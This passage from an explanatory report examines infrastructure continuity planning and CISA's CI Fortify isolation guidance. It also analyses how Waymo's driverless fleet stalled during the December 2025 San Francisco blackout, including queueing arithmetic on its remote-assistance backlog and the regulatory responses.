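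Testing seems to help organisations recover faster, though the evidence is weak. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include control systems in their continuity planning, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are estimates rather than timed recoveries, and the difference may arise because well-run companies are more likely to test. Sixteen percent have never formally tested their plans. Seven security vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, sponsored the survey.

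Water companies may be better prepared than most. In a SANS survey of the water sector, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems, and 39% could not or were unsure. The result does not show how long the 61% could operate this way.

These surveys ask about losing a whole control system, which is much worse than losing one model. If the dosing model fails, the analyser, controller and pump still work, and the operator has only to choose a dose. A model that coordinates 20 pumping stations would be harder to replace. If someone has to visit each station every four hours, and a visit takes half an hour with travel, the company needs

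20 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 2.5 people

on the road at all times. In practice that means three people on each of three shifts, or nine a day, before anyone takes a day off. A company that has cut its night shift to one operator does not have them.

### CISA's CI Fortify advice

The US government now wants companies to prepare for much longer than 48 hours. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) describes an initiative, launched on 5 May, that encourages infrastructure companies to keep essential services running while attackers disrupt their communications and outside connections. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its goal of operating safely in isolation "for weeks to months". The initiative also encourages companies to practise replacing systems or switching to manual control in case isolation fails and equipment stops working. Australia set a similar goal in October 2025, when ASD's ACSC (2025) encouraged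 owners to prepare to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services.

On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint guidance with the Australian centre, the FBI and other countries' agencies. Under the guidance, which ASD's ACSC (2026) also publishes, companies start with the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. They then identify their critical customers and set a target for each, such as millions of gallons of water a day. Next, they record every connection to the vital systems, including cloud services and suppliers' remote access, and build points where staff can cut those connections.

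Isolation happens in stages. In the guidance's example, a fictional electricity transmission company first stops employees from reaching the control systems from home, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next, it cuts all connections between office and control networks, then cuts the less important links between control networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely.

The agencies tell companies to define the trigger for each stage in advance and link it to the incident response plan. This partly solves the problem Parsons described, because a manager who approves the triggers has already made the decision, and the night shift only has to recognise when the conditions are met. Companies should also keep a paper copy of the plan and periodically test isolating all their vital systems at once, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies between them.

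Isolating a plant to protect it from attackers, as the guidance describes, can also disable its AI components. A dosing model in the supplier's cloud would stop working by the third stage, and the supplier could no longer log in to repair anything. A model on the plant's own computers would keep running but might receive no updates for months. The agencies warn that isolation forces a company to work manually and interrupts automatic exchanges with its neighbours. They also warn that in a crisis many companies will compete for the same suppliers' help. The owner needs to know at which stage each AI component would stop and who would then do its work.

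None of this advice is binding. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) argues that it will still be hard to ignore after an incident and that it raises what regulators, insurers and courts may expect. The prediction is plausible, although a law firm has some interest in making it.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

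On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis there that day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm its choice and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday. But so many requests for confirmation came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road.

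The most complete public account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state regulator on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it to let other crews in |
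| About 15:00 | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 17:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers report another car, which is blocking a fire crew on its way to a second fire |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the second car |
| 17:55 | City staff call again about the ambulance; Waymo suspends its service |
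| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Meanwhile, the city's emergency line was receiving about 40% more calls than usual, so each dispatcher waiting for Waymo was badly needed elsewhere.

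Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes among the 829 cars in the area, almost two per car, though some accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. The other 4% comes to about 64 cars that someone had to move. This fits the 62 that Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved and the two that, by Waymo's count, first responders moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and believes the true number is higher because its staff were too busy to record everything.

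Waymo itself ordered the fleet off the road. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, but it is not clear whether his request led to the decision. The mayor could do little more than ask, because state agencies have most of the power to regulate Waymo. The people who could see which cars were blocking an ambulance had no control over them, and Waymo was slow to answer its phone.

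The reports peaked after the suspension, which suggests that a fleet can take hours to stop safely. Suspending service does not remove cars already waiting in junctions. Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, although thousands of electricity customers still had no power on Monday.

### How the requests pile up

A simple queue shows how quickly a company can fall behind. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose all 70 are at work and each request takes 30 seconds, so that each assistant clears two a minute:

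70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute

If 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A new request then has to wait

600 ÷ 140 = 4.3 minutes

before an assistant looks at it. If arrivals then fall to 100 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it. The surge lasts ten minutes, but the delays last 25.

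Small changes make a large difference, because only the excess over 140 a minute accumulates.

| Change | Requests arriving per minute | Requests cleared per minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 140 | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |
| 20 more assistants | 200 | 180 | 200 | 1 minute 7 seconds |
| Cars ask a quarter less often | 150 | 140 | 100 | 43 seconds |
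| A third of the cars leave the road beforehand | 133 | 140 | 0 | None |

The last row supports suspending part of a service early. Ten minutes into the surge, a company has to retrieve or guide 600 stationary cars, but at the start it could have sent a third of them to park while they were still moving.

These numbers are too simple to reproduce what happened in San Francisco. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request would have cleared them in 50 minutes, yet the trouble lasted for hours. Requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or some cars may have sent several. The assistants also had to cover other cities.

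In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests can be poor enough to make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other, so an assistant who cleared the third car in a line would achieve nothing until someone cleared the first.

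The order of the queue also matters to everyone else on the road. Suppose ten of the 600 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles. If the assistants work in order of arrival, those ten may wait four minutes. If the ten go first, 70 assistants can look at all of them at once. But someone has to tell the assistants which cars are urgent, and in San Francisco the people who knew were on hold with Waymo's hotline. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo later attributed the hotline's slow answers to the same surge in requests, so the main way to report an urgent case failed along with the ordinary queue.

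### An exceptional event or a management failure?

At the state regulator's hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer called the blackout "a novel and challenging event" (transcript in CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. On this account, the checks were a sensible safety measure faced with an unusually large disaster. The cars' record at 7,000 dark signals supports this account, as does the fact that nearly all the stalled cars eventually drove on.

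Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that the company had been unable to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. Firefighters moved the first car at about 14:20, three hours and 35 minutes before the company suspended service.

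Both accounts can be true, but Koopman's explains more. Waymo concedes that its checks had not kept up with the size of its fleet, and it knew how large the fleet was. A widespread power cut is foreseeable in a city that expects earthquakes. SFMTA reports that in June 2025 dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Waymo therefore had a warning about its hotline six months earlier, on a smaller scale.

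Waymo's slowness to suspend service was partly defensible. Passengers were in some of the cars, at least one train station had closed, and a mass order to pull over could have put more obstacles in the road. Early on, the company could not have known how long the power would be out. These are reasons to plan a gradual withdrawal in advance, with triggers such as the number of cars waiting or the age of the oldest request. A manager who has to devise the plan during a blackout will probably wait too long.

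The design of the checks also contributed, because a car whose request goes unanswered stays where it is, which is safe in a parking space but can block an ambulance at a junction. Smith has long argued that SAE J3016, the standard for classifying automated vehicles, should set a minimum for what counts as a safe resting state. He thinks a car that stops in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that can get itself out of the way.

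### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo updated the software across its fleet to give cars more information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and ask for help less often. It also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told city supervisors in March that "we did not perform well" and said the company now kept a line open for large events.

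Asking for help less often shortens the queue but also removes a check. If the extra confirmations prevented even a few dangerous crossings, some of that protection is now gone. Waymo presumably judged that its cars no longer needed the check, but outsiders can't tell whether that is right without its data on refused confirmations.

Waymo was reluctant to share such data. At the January hearing, Judge Robert Mason asked whether even the number of stopped cars was confidential. Waymo's lawyer said it was, because a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals and learn how heavily the company used its fleet. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports sceptical chuckles from the audience. Waymo later voluntarily released the number of cars and stoppages. The city still could not tell where each car had stopped or for how long, which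 it needs to know to plan ambulance routes. SFCTA notes that at the March hearing the company again declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

A 2024 state law, AB 1777, already addresses part of the problem. From 1 July 2026, it requires companies to staff a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This helps only if that person can move the car or reach someone who can.

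The regulator initially responded by collecting evidence for new rules. SFMTA asked it to go further and, together with the state's motor vehicle department, require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, rehearse with them, and share the data needed to judge the plans. The city's emergency and fire departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software. At the hearing, Cooper would not commit to that but was willing to discuss it.

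### Should firefighters move private cars?

When a driverless car blocks a fire crew, a firefighter first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter talks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone, and a remote employee tries to move the car. If that fails too, the company can release control so that the firefighter can move it. Each attempt takes the firefighter away from the emergency.

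City officials told the March hearing that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" and that removing the cars was not the city's job. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the industry. Waymo accepted that it relied on first responders too much.

The company has nevertheless trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, and some of that training will always be necessary. If a car is blocking access to a burning building, a firefighter standing beside it can probably move it sooner than a tow truck coming from across a gridlocked city. Forbidding this because a private company owns the car would be foolish.

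Firefighters therefore need the power to move a car, but Waymo should have enough staff, tow trucks and telephone operators to clear its fleet without them, and should show the city how it arrived at the numbers. The city could also charge for each car that its crews have to move. A fee would give Waymo a reason to hire more people, though it would not have prevented the ambulance's 40-minute delay in reaching its patient.
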